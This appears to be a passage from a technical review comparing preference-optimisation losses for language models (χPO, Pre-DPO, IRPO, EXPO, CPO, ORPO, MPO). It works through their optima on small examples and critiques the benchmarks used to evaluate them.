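The extra $z$ comes from the χ²-divergence, which penalises the squared difference between each ratio and 1. RLHF with a χ² penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of f-DPO. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL penalty alongside the χ² penalty. The combined divergence has the derivative $z+\log z$, so χPO is a case of f-DPO, apart from the clipping. The KL penalty can be arbitrarily small without weakening their guarantee.

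For large ratios, the new link grows roughly in proportion to the ratio rather than its logarithm. A response's ratio at the optimum can therefore reach only about $1+R/\beta$, up to a constant factor, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. With a reward range of 1 and β=0.1, these are 11 and about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on how well the reference covers a policy, which they measure by $C^{\pi}$, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses that π generates. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives half the time has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives a one-in-a-thousand answer has a coefficient of 1,000. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward and let π′ be any policy one would like to match. With a suitable β, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the χPO policy satisfies

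$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_{\chi\text{PO}})\ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, Π is the set of policies the model can express and $V$ bounds the implicit reward differences. The only coverage that matters is that of π′, whereas the corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in Π. The result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a model able to express the χPO optimum. The best β also depends on $C^{\pi'}$, and a developer who sets β without knowing it gets a weaker bound, with the coefficient squared under the root.

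The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the bound loose. If people prefer the best response to the worst one 99% of the time, the factor is about 9,800. The bound is therefore much more useful for understanding how the error depends on coverage than for estimating how many comparisons a developer needs.

A small example in the paper shows how χPO differs from DPO. In one version, the reference gives a decent answer 50% of the time, a poor one 40% of the time, and two rare answers 5% of the time each. The decent answer has a true reward of 0.5, one rare answer has a reward of 1, and the other two have 0. About one in eight datasets of ten comparisons contains neither rare answer, and the fitted reward may then be 1 for the wrong rare answer. With that mistake, DPO at β=0.1 gives the worthless rare answer 94% of the time, and the average true reward falls from the reference's 0.30 to 0.03. χPO with the same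 β and the same mistaken reward gives that answer 26% of the time and raises the average true reward to 0.36.

In this case, DPO also lowers the probability of every answer in the data, including the decent one, which drops from 50% to 6%. Several researchers have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this extrapolation to unseen responses is one cause.

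A larger β would have prevented DPO's failure here, since its average reward is 0.33 at β=0.5. Huang and colleagues' claim is about what happens as the amount of data grows. In their simulations of this problem, with the best β for each method, DPO approaches the decent answer's reward exponentially more slowly than χPO. In a more elaborate construction, DPO fails at every β. They also compare the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, but they base their claim of robustness on the theorem.

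None of this helps with preservation. Clipping leaves the loss quasi-convex, and although it introduces corners where ψ isn't differentiable, the proof of Theorem 3.1 never uses derivatives. χPO's optima in the running example, with an 80% preference, are:

| β | Matched reference | Even reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.517 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.670 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

If we lower β until the even reference reaches 0.8, the matched one reaches 0.953, slightly higher than under DPO. The new link restrains responses whose probability has multiplied many times, but a probability that starts at 0.5 can at most double. χPO also has weak interpolation. Huang and colleagues note that its policy goes to the reference as β grows and to the highest-reward response as β goes to zero.

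The clip does help when labels are scarce. If A won the only comparison, the loss stops falling once the bracket reaches $2R$. With $R=\log 4$ and β=1, a policy that starts at the reference can stop with A's probability at 0.959 on the matched prompt and 0.818 on the even one. f-DPO without the clip would push that probability to 1 on both.

Huang and colleagues also examine a remedy from several 2024 papers, which add a supervised term to DPO's loss to reward the policy for giving high probability to the reference's responses. They show that this remedy lacks χPO's guarantee unless the set of policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet. It doesn't ensure preservation either. Adding the term to DPO at β=1 with a weight of 1 lowers the matched prompt's final probability from 0.941 to 0.902, so an explicit regulariser reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it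 while DPO's own term remains in the loss.

### Pre-DPO: a reference that has already been trained

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, change the reference instead of the link. They start from the gradient of DPO's loss, in which each pair has the weight

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}\Big).$$

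The reference thus determines how much the policy learns from each pair. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and later the reference mostly constrains the policy. Pan and colleagues first train the fine-tuned model with standard DPO or with SimPO, a variant that has no reference model. They then return to the original fine-tuned model and train it with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first round as the reference. This "guiding" reference gives more weight to pairs that it ranks the same way as the labels and less to pairs that it ranks the opposite way.

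The Pre-DPO experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion, with settings tuned for every method. Pre-DPO improved on its starting methods by an average of 2.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison model's.

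At least when both rounds use DPO and preferences are known, the gain must come from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum, which fits Pan and colleagues' explanation in terms of weights. The second round doesn't create a new kind of optimum. Each round multiplies its reference's odds by the human odds raised to $1/\beta$, so two rounds at β=1 have the same optimum as one round at β=0.5. At that optimum, the policy reaches 0.985 from the matched reference and 0.941 from the even one. Theorem 3.1 doesn't strictly apply, because the policy in the denominator is no longer the one to preserve, but the result on the good prompt is worse than after one round.

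The weights also have a drawback for anyone who cares about the spread of preferences. Suppose the guide gives A a probability of 0.8 and the policy starts at 0.5, with β=1. Labels for A then start with a weight of 0.8 and labels for B with 0.2. Since A wins 80% of the comparisons, the initial push towards A is twice as strong as in ordinary DPO. The down-weighted pairs on a prompt like this one are the minority's choices, though Pan and colleagues describe such pairs as conflicting or hard to learn.

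### IRPO: regularising towards the winners

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, drop the reference model. They treat the preferred responses in the dataset as samples from one policy, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones as samples from another, $\pi_l$. Their objective replaces RLHF's KL penalty with a KL penalty towards $\pi_w$, and subtracts $\beta\log\pi_l(y)$ from the reward so that the policy avoids responses typical of the rejected ones. The usual reparameterisation then gives DPO's loss with $\pi_w/\pi_l$ in place of the reference model. Neither policy is available, so they train a classifier, in effect the kind of separate scoring model that DPO had removed, to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, and use its odds to estimate the ratio.

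Suppose A wins 80% of the comparisons in the A/B example, so that it makes up 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then 4 for A and ¼ for B, so the substitution amounts to using a reference with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of A. At β=1 the labels multiply these odds by another 4, which counts the same labels three times and gives A an optimal probability of 0.985, regardless of the fine-tuned model's probabilities. Raising β doesn't return the policy to the fine-tuned model, since A's probability falls only to 0.941 as β goes to infinity. IRPO therefore fails both tests, though it does correct a lopsided model on evenly split prompts, where its optimum is 0.5.

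Jang and colleagues compared IRPO with DPO on two Llama 3 set-ups and two Mistral ones, using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. IRPO had the higher raw win rate in all eight comparisons. The gap was widest for the instruction-tuned Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, at 38.1% for IRPO and 22.7% for DPO. After correction for length, those win rates were closer, at 28.1% and 25.4%. On Arena-Hard, IRPO's style-controlled scores were lower than DPO's in all four set-ups, so some of its advantage probably comes from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

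Like the results for Pre-DPO, these win rates do not test the two theorems. When a judge compares single answers, a model scores higher the more often it gives the best-liked answer, so a policy that always gives A would score above one that gives A 80% of the time.

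## EXPO's two losses and the policies they produce

Ratio-based losses divide the policy's probabilities by the reference's, and none can keep a good reference intact while improving a bad one. Hu and colleagues designed explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) without that division. EXPO fits the policy's own probabilities to human preferences and brings in the reference separately, with a weight λ. It has two versions, a *compositional* loss that adds two terms and a *regression* loss that looks more like IPO's. Hu and colleagues had already proposed a loss with the same aims, TYPO, in their 2024 preprint.

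Both versions use the policy's *pairwise preference*,

$$p_\theta(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}.$$

This is the probability that the policy produces $y_1$, given that it produces one of the two. The reference's pairwise preference, $p_{\text{ref}}$, has the same form. The A/B example has no other responses, so $p_\theta(A\succ B)$ is the policy's probability of A.

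### The compositional loss

The compositional loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The first term equals $-\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l)$. Its average over many labels is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the human preference probability to the policy's pairwise preference. This average is therefore lowest when the two are equal, and the policy that makes them equal on every pair is the preference-matching policy.

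The second term is a KL penalty in the opposite direction to RLHF's. Up to a constant, it is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses generated by the reference model, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. A developer can generate them once, before training, whereas RLHF's penalty needs fresh samples from the changing policy. They need no labels, so the prompts can come from outside the preference data.

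Hu and colleagues mention RLHF's direction of the KL divergence, optimised by reinforcement learning, as an alternative they did not pursue. Either direction would pass their two tests, since both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference. The direction they chose rules out complete collapse, because its penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference can produce.

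### The regression loss and Proposition 4.1

The regression loss sets a target for each pair, a weighted average of the reference's pairwise preference and the human one, and penalises the squared distance from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l)-\big[\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-\lambda)\,p^*(y_w\succ y_l)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. Developers don't know $p^*$, but Proposition 4.1 shows that they can replace it with 1. The target for the winning response then becomes $\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}+(1-\lambda)$, and the loss changes only by a constant.

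The A/B example shows why. With the even reference and λ=0.2, the target for A's probability is $0.2\times0.5+0.8=0.9$ when A wins a comparison. When B wins, the target for B is 0.9, so the target for A is 0.1. People pick A 80% of the time, so the average target is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. Putting the true 80% into the original formula gives the same target. A squared error is lowest at the average of its targets, so the two losses have the same minimiser.

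The substitution works because the target is linear in the human probability, and a 0-or-1 label equals that probability on average. Hu and colleagues also consider a version that averages log-odds, but point out that it allows no such substitution. The log-odds of a single label are infinite, and the average of log-odds is generally not the log-odds of the average.

### Averaging probabilities

For two responses, we can find the optimum of both losses exactly. (Hu and colleagues do not give these formulas, but each takes only a line or two of calculus.) Let $p$ be the human preference for A, $q$ the reference's probability of A and $a$ the policy's. The compositional loss is then, up to a constant,

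$$-(p+\lambda q)\log a-\big[(1-p)+\lambda(1-q)\big]\log(1-a),$$

and it is lowest at

$$a=\frac{p+\lambda q}{1+\lambda}.$$

The regression loss is lowest at $a=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)p$. Both are weighted averages of the reference's probability and the human one. The reference's share of the average is λ in the regression loss and λ/(1+λ) in the compositional loss, so a regression λ of 0.2 corresponds to a compositional λ of 0.25. With an 80% preference for A, the optimum is:

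| Reference's share | Compositional λ | Matched reference (0.8) | Even reference (0.5) | Reference at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.805 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the matched reference, the policy stays at 0.8 at every λ. With the other two, it moves from the reference towards 0.8 without passing it. DPO at β=1 moved the policy further away, from a reference of 0.9 to 0.973. DPO also can't correct a biased reference when people are evenly split, but EXPO can. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and people are indifferent, giving the reference a share of 0.2 brings the policy down to 0.58.

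The difference shows at the first training step. With known preferences, DPO's loss has an initial slope of $-0.3\beta$ in the policy's log-odds on both the matched prompt and the even one. The compositional loss has an initial slope of $q-p$, because the KL term is flat at the reference. This slope is zero on the matched prompt and $-0.3$ on the even one. EXPO therefore changes the policy only on the even prompt at first, and stopping early still preserves the policy on the matched prompt as long as the labels match the true proportions.

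Averaging log-odds would protect the good prompt just as averaging probabilities does, because the weights add up to one in both cases. DPO gives the reference's log-odds a weight of 1 and the human log-odds a weight of 1/β. These always add up to more than one, so the policy overshoots when the reference already agrees with people. Weights of λ and 1−λ would leave the matched reference at 0.8 and, at λ=0.2, would take the even one to 0.752. Hu and colleagues set this version aside because it can't use single labels. They average probabilities instead, which makes the loss usable with ordinary data.

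Because EXPO's optimum averages probabilities, it keeps some of the reference's probability on a bad response. Suppose everybody rejects B as harmful, and the reference produces it half the time. With a reference share of 0.2, EXPO's optimum still produces B 10% of the time, however many people label it. Getting B below 1% requires a share below 0.02. DPO would remove B altogether, as would averaging log-odds. In safety training, where some responses should have almost no probability, keeping B is arguably worse than DPO's overshoot.

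### Propositions 4.2 and 4.3

Under the conditions of Theorem 3.1, the minimiser of either EXPO loss equals the preference-matching policy on every good prompt, even when it improves on the reference elsewhere (Proposition 4.2, preservation). For the compositional loss, the preference-matching policy minimises the human term on any prompt. On a good prompt the reference is that same policy, so it also minimises the KL term, and λ makes no difference. For the regression loss, the target on a good prompt is an average of two equal numbers. An unrestricted policy can treat each prompt separately, so the bad prompts don't affect the minimiser on the good ones.

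The proposition establishes only that improvement on the bad prompts is possible, but the compositional loss improves every bad prompt at every finite λ, as measured by the human term. At the reference, the KL term is zero and flat, while the human term still slopes downwards on a bad prompt, so the minimiser must have a lower human term than the reference does.

Both losses have strong interpolation (Proposition 4.3). As λ goes to zero, only the human term remains and the policy becomes the preference-matching one. As λ goes to infinity for the compositional loss, or to 1 for the regression loss, only the reference matters. Like the proof for DPO, this proof covers only the two limits, not the values of λ between them.

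A loss can pass the preservation test without using the reference at all. With λ=0, EXPO reaches the preference-matching policy from any starting point, so it preserves a good reference and fully corrects a bad one. If the preferences are known and the goal is the preference-matching policy, a positive λ only makes the result worse. For example, the even reference stops at 0.74 instead of reaching 0.8. A developer would want a positive λ when there are too few labels to trust, a case Proposition 4.2 doesn't cover.

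### What happens with few labels

If A won the only comparison on a prompt, the observed preference for A is 100%. With a reference share of 0.2, both losses then raise A's probability from 0.8 to 0.96 on the matched prompt and from 0.5 to 0.9 on the even one. If B won instead, A's probability falls to 0.16 and 0.1 respectively. Preservation therefore depends on having data that reflect the true proportions. Both losses still give less extreme probabilities than DPO, which goes to 1 or 0 whatever β is, and their results still depend on λ and the reference.

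The compositional optimum has a neat interpretation here. With $n$ labels of which $k$ favour A, it equals

$$\frac{k+\lambda nq}{n+\lambda n},$$

as though the developer had added λ imaginary labels for each real one, split between A and B in the reference's proportions. DPO treats the reference as a separate piece of evidence about which response is better, and multiplies the odds. EXPO treats it as an earlier sample of the same population's votes, and pools the two. If the labels merely repeat what the reference has already learned, pooling changes nothing, so EXPO avoids the double counting that makes DPO overshoot.

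EXPO's pooling differs from standard statistical practice, where the number of imaginary labels is fixed and the real ones eventually outweigh them. In EXPO both terms are averages, so the imaginary labels increase in proportion to the real ones. The even prompt therefore remains at 0.74 with unlimited data. Developers would have to lower λ themselves as labels accumulate.

With one label per prompt and a reference share of 0.2, the trained policy's root-mean-square error from the true 80% is 0.32 on the matched prompt and 0.33 on the even one. The untrained reference does better on both, with errors of 0 and 0.3, and it also does better than a policy that fits every label exactly. With ten labels per prompt, the trained policy's errors fall to 0.10 and 0.12, which is better than the reference on the even prompt but still worse on the matched one. With one label, the best reference share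 on the even prompt would be 0.64. Hu and colleagues used much lower values in their tests on Anthropic's dialogues, setting λ to 0.2 for the regression loss and 0.05 for the compositional one. They found that raising the former to 0.5 made little difference.

In practice, a network pools labels from similar prompts. If it has to treat 1,000 prompts alike and 800 of their labels favour A, EXPO keeps a matched reference's probability of A at 0.8 on all of them, whereas DPO at β=1 raises it to 0.941. This is perhaps the most realistic argument for EXPO on data with one label per prompt, but it holds only until the network begins to memorise individual labels. EXPO then moves the probability of A towards 0.96 on the 800 prompts whose labels favour A and towards 0.16 on the other 200.

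Pooling can also make the policy worse on prompts where the reference was already good. Hu and colleagues argue that constraints such as early stopping pose no problem for EXPO, because its derivation never assumed an unrestricted policy. This is true of the derivation, but the proof of preservation treats each prompt separately. Suppose a model can't distinguish two prompts, and the reference gives A a probability of 0.8 on both. People prefer A 80% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. If the reference has a share of 0.2, the separate targets are 0.8 and 0.56, and the best single probability for both is 0.68. The policy gets worse on the first prompt, as Theorem 3.1 says it must under DPO, but here the cause is the network's inability to distinguish the prompts.

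### More than two responses

With three responses, the regression loss can set targets that no policy can meet. Take the numbers from Hu and colleagues' own simulations, a preference-matching policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for responses X, Y and Z, and a reference of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At λ=0.5 the averaged targets are:

| Pair | Human preference | Reference's preference | Target | Target odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
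| X over Y | 66.7% | 50% | 58.3% | 1.4 |
| Y over Z | 75% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 2.43 |
| X over Z | 85.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 3.2 |

If a policy's odds are 1.4 for X over Y and 2.43 for Y over Z, its odds for X over Z must be 1.4 × 2.43 ≈ 3.4, but the target odds are 3.2. Each column of percentages fits the Bradley-Terry model on its own, but their average does not. Hu and colleagues write only that the policy's preference is approximately equal to the average.

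In this example the conflict is harmless. If the three pairs are equally common, the least-squares policy is about 0.493, 0.357 and 0.150, which is within half a percentage point of each target. The conflict can be much larger when human and reference preferences are strong but different. Suppose people prefer X to Y at 99 to 1 and are indifferent between Y and Z, while the reference gives X and Y equal probability and makes Y 99 times as likely as Z. At λ=0.5, the targets for the first two pairs imply odds of about 8.5 for X over Z, but the target odds for X over Z are 99. The policy then depends on how often each pair appears in the data, which wasn't so for DPO with an unrestricted policy. The two propositions still hold, because the targets are consistent on good prompts and at both ends of λ's range.

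The compositional loss never sets inconsistent targets, but with three responses its optimum is also not the simple average. For the same policies and equally common pairs, λ=0.25 gives probabilities of about 0.535, 0.342 and 0.123, compared with 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12 for an average with a reference share of 0.2. The reference influences the optimum more than the two-response formula predicts because each comparison involves only two of the three responses, while the KL term covers all of them. The same λ will therefore give the reference a different amount of influence on prompts with different numbers of plausible responses.

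### Long responses and the regression loss

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the odds between two long responses are usually extreme. Suppose two responses have 100 and 120 tokens, and the average log-probability per token is −1 in both. The log-odds are then 20 in favour of the shorter one, or odds of nearly 500 million to 1.

Write $D$ for the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so that $p_\theta=\sigma(D)$, and $T$ for the target. The slope of the regression loss in $D$ is

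$$2\,(p_\theta-T)\,p_\theta\,(1-p_\theta).$$

The product of the last two factors approaches zero when $p_\theta$ is close to 0 or 1. If people prefer the 120-token response and λ is 0.2, the slope at the start of training has a magnitude of about $3\times10^{-9}$, compared with 0.2 for a pair with even odds. The model therefore learns essentially nothing from the long pair, even though its prediction for that pair is badly wrong. Hu and colleagues criticise IPO because its gradients can become arbitrarily steep. The regression loss avoids this problem, but its gradients can vanish, which leaves a saturated pair at the reference's odds whether the reference was good or bad.

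The compositional loss doesn't have this problem when the reference favours the wrong response, because the slope of its human term is $-(1-p_\theta)$, which is very nearly −1 in the example. DPO and IPO avoid it because their log-ratios all start at zero, so length doesn't matter at first.

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would prevent the saturation. Both responses would then score −1, and the pair would start at even odds. Hu and colleagues say that developers commonly apply length normalisation to DPO-like methods without reporting it, and they leave its use in EXPO to future work, which suggests that their reported results didn't use it. They don't explain how the regression loss could train real models despite saturation. Perhaps enough pairs had similar probabilities for training to work. Adam would help somewhat by rescaling small gradients, but it can't restore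 the balance between pairs in the same batch whose gradients differ by a factor of millions.

Normalisation would also change what the propositions mean. The loss would fit the normalised scores to human preferences, and the actual probabilities of the responses would no longer match those preferences. Without normalisation, a real model's odds between long responses are so extreme that its reference could hardly ever count as good, because people seldom prefer one response to another at odds like 500 million to 1.

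### Whether a reward remains

In the abstract of the ICML paper, Hu and colleagues say that EXPO "requires no analogous reparameterization to achieve an implicit reward". The first term of the compositional loss makes this less clear-cut than it sounds, since

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right)=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model whose reward is $\log\pi_\theta(y)$. It is also DPO's loss with β=1 and a uniform reference. SimPO's abstract calls a similar quantity, the average log-probability of a response, "the implicit reward", as quoted in *Reinforcement Learning*, an online collection of paper summaries. Hu and colleagues describe SimPO as DPO with a constant reference, plus a margin and length normalisation, so EXPO's first term is close to SimPO without those two additions.

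EXPO removes the particular reward that DPO derives from RLHF. Its score no longer includes the reference policy, and no step assumes that the policy maximises a reward under a KL penalty. The title's claim is fair in that narrow sense, but the policy still doubles as a model of how much people like each response, and it keeps the weaknesses of this dual role.

Moving the reference into its own term doesn't fix one of those weaknesses, which appears in Gopalan and colleagues' example of a one-parameter policy that DPO makes worse than its reference. The reference in that example is uniform, so EXPO with λ=0 gives the same policy as DPO with β=1. That policy's average reward is 0.85, compared with 1 for the reference. Raising λ to 0.25 in EXPO's compositional loss increases the average reward only to 0.87.

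EXPO still depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If majority preferences form a cycle, the preference-matching policy that EXPO is supposed to preserve doesn't exist.

### Earlier losses with an explicit term

Preference losses had included separate likelihood terms before EXPO appeared. According to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library, DPO usually widens the gap between two responses by making the rejected one less likely rather than by making the preferred one more likely. This is one reason developers often add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. The term is now a routine option in training software. For example, *DPO Loss*, a manual page for the Twinkle training library, lists a weight for it, set to zero by default. A related method, Smaug, adds a term that keeps the preferred response's likelihood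 high, which matters most when the two responses differ by only a few words.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) goes further and drops the reference from DPO's loss, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w).$$

ORPO's main term is the supervised loss, to which it adds a small penalty based on the odds of each response, $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Hu and colleagues note that it is appealing because it merges fine-tuning and preference training into a single stage. Neither method regularises towards the reference policy, but ORPO's supervised term pulls the policy towards the preferred responses.

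The closest forerunner of EXPO is maximum preference optimisation (MPO). *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) uses the same pairwise preference as EXPO and proposes two losses. One is $-\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l)$, which is identical to the first term of EXPO's compositional loss. The other is $-p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l)$. MPO adds two regularisers to either loss: $-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, averaged over the reference model's training data, and a similar term for pretraining data. With the logarithmic loss and no pretraining term, MPO has the same form as EXPO's compositional loss, except that its regulariser is averaged over the reference model's training data instead of samples from the reference model. The two regularisers are nearly the same if the reference model fits its training data well and the prompts are the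 same.

Jiang and colleagues observe that the logarithmic loss trains a model to match preference probabilities, which they regard as suboptimal when people disagree. They still use it early in training because it is faster than the plain loss, whose gradient goes to zero as $p_\theta$ nears 0 or 1. EXPO's regression loss saturates in the same way. After enough steps they switch to the plain loss, which maximises the chance of producing the preferred response.

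The A/B example separates these methods clearly. The table gives optima that follow from each loss but do not appear in the papers themselves, with MPO's pretraining term left out:

| Loss | Known 80%: matched reference | Known 80%: even reference | One label for A: matched reference | One label for A: even reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPO, reference share 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| MPO's final loss, β=0.25 | 0.939 | 0.833 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
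| CPO, β=1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| ORPO, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, β=1, plus supervised loss on winners | 0.902 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, β=1, plus supervised loss on reference samples | 0.902 | 0.65 | 0.956 | 0.75 |

CPO at β=1 passes the preservation test because it doesn't use the reference policy and both of its terms lead to the preference-matching policy. Without the reference, it can't interpolate between the two policies, and at smaller β it overshoots slightly. A supervised loss on the winners doesn't protect against a single misleading label, because it is computed only on the winner of that comparison. A supervised loss on reference samples gives some protection and keeps the result finite.

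MPO's final loss has an explicit regulariser and no policy-to-reference ratio, but it fails both of Hu and colleagues' tests. It raises the matched reference to 0.939, and the policy it produces approaches the single-answer policy as β goes to zero. An explicit regulariser is therefore not enough to pass, because the preference term must also be lowest at the preference-matching policy. This is true of the logarithmic loss that Jiang and colleagues abandon halfway through.

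Their experiments do give evidence that an explicit term helps a model keep skills unrelated to the preference data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two kinds of material, a set of everyday sentence-completion questions called HellaSwag and a set of mathematics problems, and then trained it on Anthropic's dialogues. Accuracy afterwards was:

| Test | After fine-tuning | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
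| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

MPO lost almost nothing, while DPO and IPO lost several points on every test. On a test of truthfulness, which is closer to the subject of the dialogues, MPO improved nearly as much as DPO. However, MPO's regulariser continued to train the model on the fine-tuning data, which is presumably why two of its scores rose above their starting point. DPO and IPO did not get this extra training, so a fairer comparison would have given them the same data through a supervised term. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated training could overfit the reference data, and did not test different weights for the regulariser.

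## The experiments comparing EXPO with DPO and IPO

EXPO's guarantees apply to the exact minimiser of each loss when human preferences are known. Hu and colleagues first checked them on small problems where they set the preferences themselves. They then trained language models on ordinary preference data, where the guarantees don't strictly apply.

### Interpolation with three responses

The first test adapts the small problem that Azar and colleagues used for IPO. It has three responses and no prompt. Preferences follow a preference-matching policy that gives the responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The trained policy has one free parameter per response, so it can represent any distribution. Hu and colleagues trained it with DPO, IPO and the compositional EXPO loss for 1,000 passes through the data, and with the Jensen-Shannon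 version of f-DPO for 3,000 passes because it learned more slowly. They almost turned off the regularisation by setting β (for the ratio-based losses) and λ (for EXPO) to $10^{-5}$.

EXPO's policy gave the three responses probabilities close to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the other three methods put all the probability on the first response. When β and λ were 100 instead, every policy stayed at the reference policy. For values in between, EXPO's final policy moved smoothly from the reference to the preference-matching policy. The regression loss converged similarly.

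The algebra predicts these results, and the experiment adds one small finding about f-DPO. Theorem 3.6 shows only that f-DPO can't reach the preference-matching policy, whereas in this test it went to the single answer.

A β of $10^{-5}$ is far below what anyone uses to train a language model, but DPO's result doesn't depend on such an extreme setting. At β=0.1, its exact optimum already gives the first response a probability of 0.999. IPO's optimum at β=0.1 is much less concentrated, at about 0.81, 0.19 and 0.01 if all pairs are equally common. At β=1, before it collapses, DPO's optimum is 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, which is close to the target because this reference is fairly even. A plot of the final policies against β is therefore more informative than the single run at $10^{-5}$, which shows only the end point.

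### Preservation with two prompts

The second test has two prompts, each with three responses. On the good prompt, the reference policy already matches the preferences. On the bad prompt, it gives the first response too much probability and the third too little. Hu and colleagues report that, as β fell, the policies trained with DPO, IPO and f-DPO moved further from the target on the good prompt. Only EXPO improved the policy on the bad prompt without making it worse on the good one, and it did so over a wide range of λ.

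The exact optima make the pattern easier to see. The table calculates them from the formulas for each loss, assuming known preferences and equally common pairs:

| Policy | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| Reference | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| DPO, β=1 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.22 |
| IPO, β=1 | 0.65, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.62, 0.17, 0.21 |
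| EXPO (compositional), λ=0.25 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46, 0.20, 0.34 |

DPO and IPO make the policy worse on both prompts. This is a worse outcome than the trade-off in Theorem 3.1, where improving the policy on one prompt damages it on the other. The cause is the choice of bad prompt. People like its first and third responses equally, but a ratio-based loss keeps the odds between two equally liked responses at their reference value, here 3 to 1. DPO can only remove the second response, whose probability was already right. As β goes to zero, DPO's policy approaches 0.75, 0 and 0.25, moving further from the target with every step.

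So the test does demonstrate a real weakness of DPO, its inability to correct a bias between equally liked responses, but it isn't a clean demonstration of the trade-off. A bad prompt with the same preferences as the good one and an even reference would have been better for that, since DPO could then have improved it. (The labels in the actual runs were random draws, so the trained policies needn't follow the exact optima.)

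The set-up also favours EXPO because each prompt has its own parameters, so what the policy learns on one cannot affect the other. In a language model, all prompts share parameters, and EXPO can then make the policy worse on a good prompt by treating it like a bad one. Neither synthetic test covers shared parameters or scarce labels, the conditions under which developers train real models.

### Pythia 2.8B on dialogues and film reviews

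For the first language-model tests, Hu and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023 that is very small by 2026 standards. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogues, used the result as the reference model, and then trained it with each method for one pass through the data. They ran a similar comparison on IMDb film reviews.

GPT-4o judged the outcome. For each test dialogue it compared the trained model's response with the one that people had preferred in the dataset, and chose the more helpful and harmless of the two. The instructions told it to ignore length and style, and the order of the two responses was random. (Rafailov and colleagues' original test covered only helpfulness.)

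Hu and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in win rate over DPO and IPO with both EXPO losses. They don't describe a significance test, and the text and tables report no error bars or repeated training runs for the language-model experiments. They say run-to-run variation is negligible in the synthetic tests.

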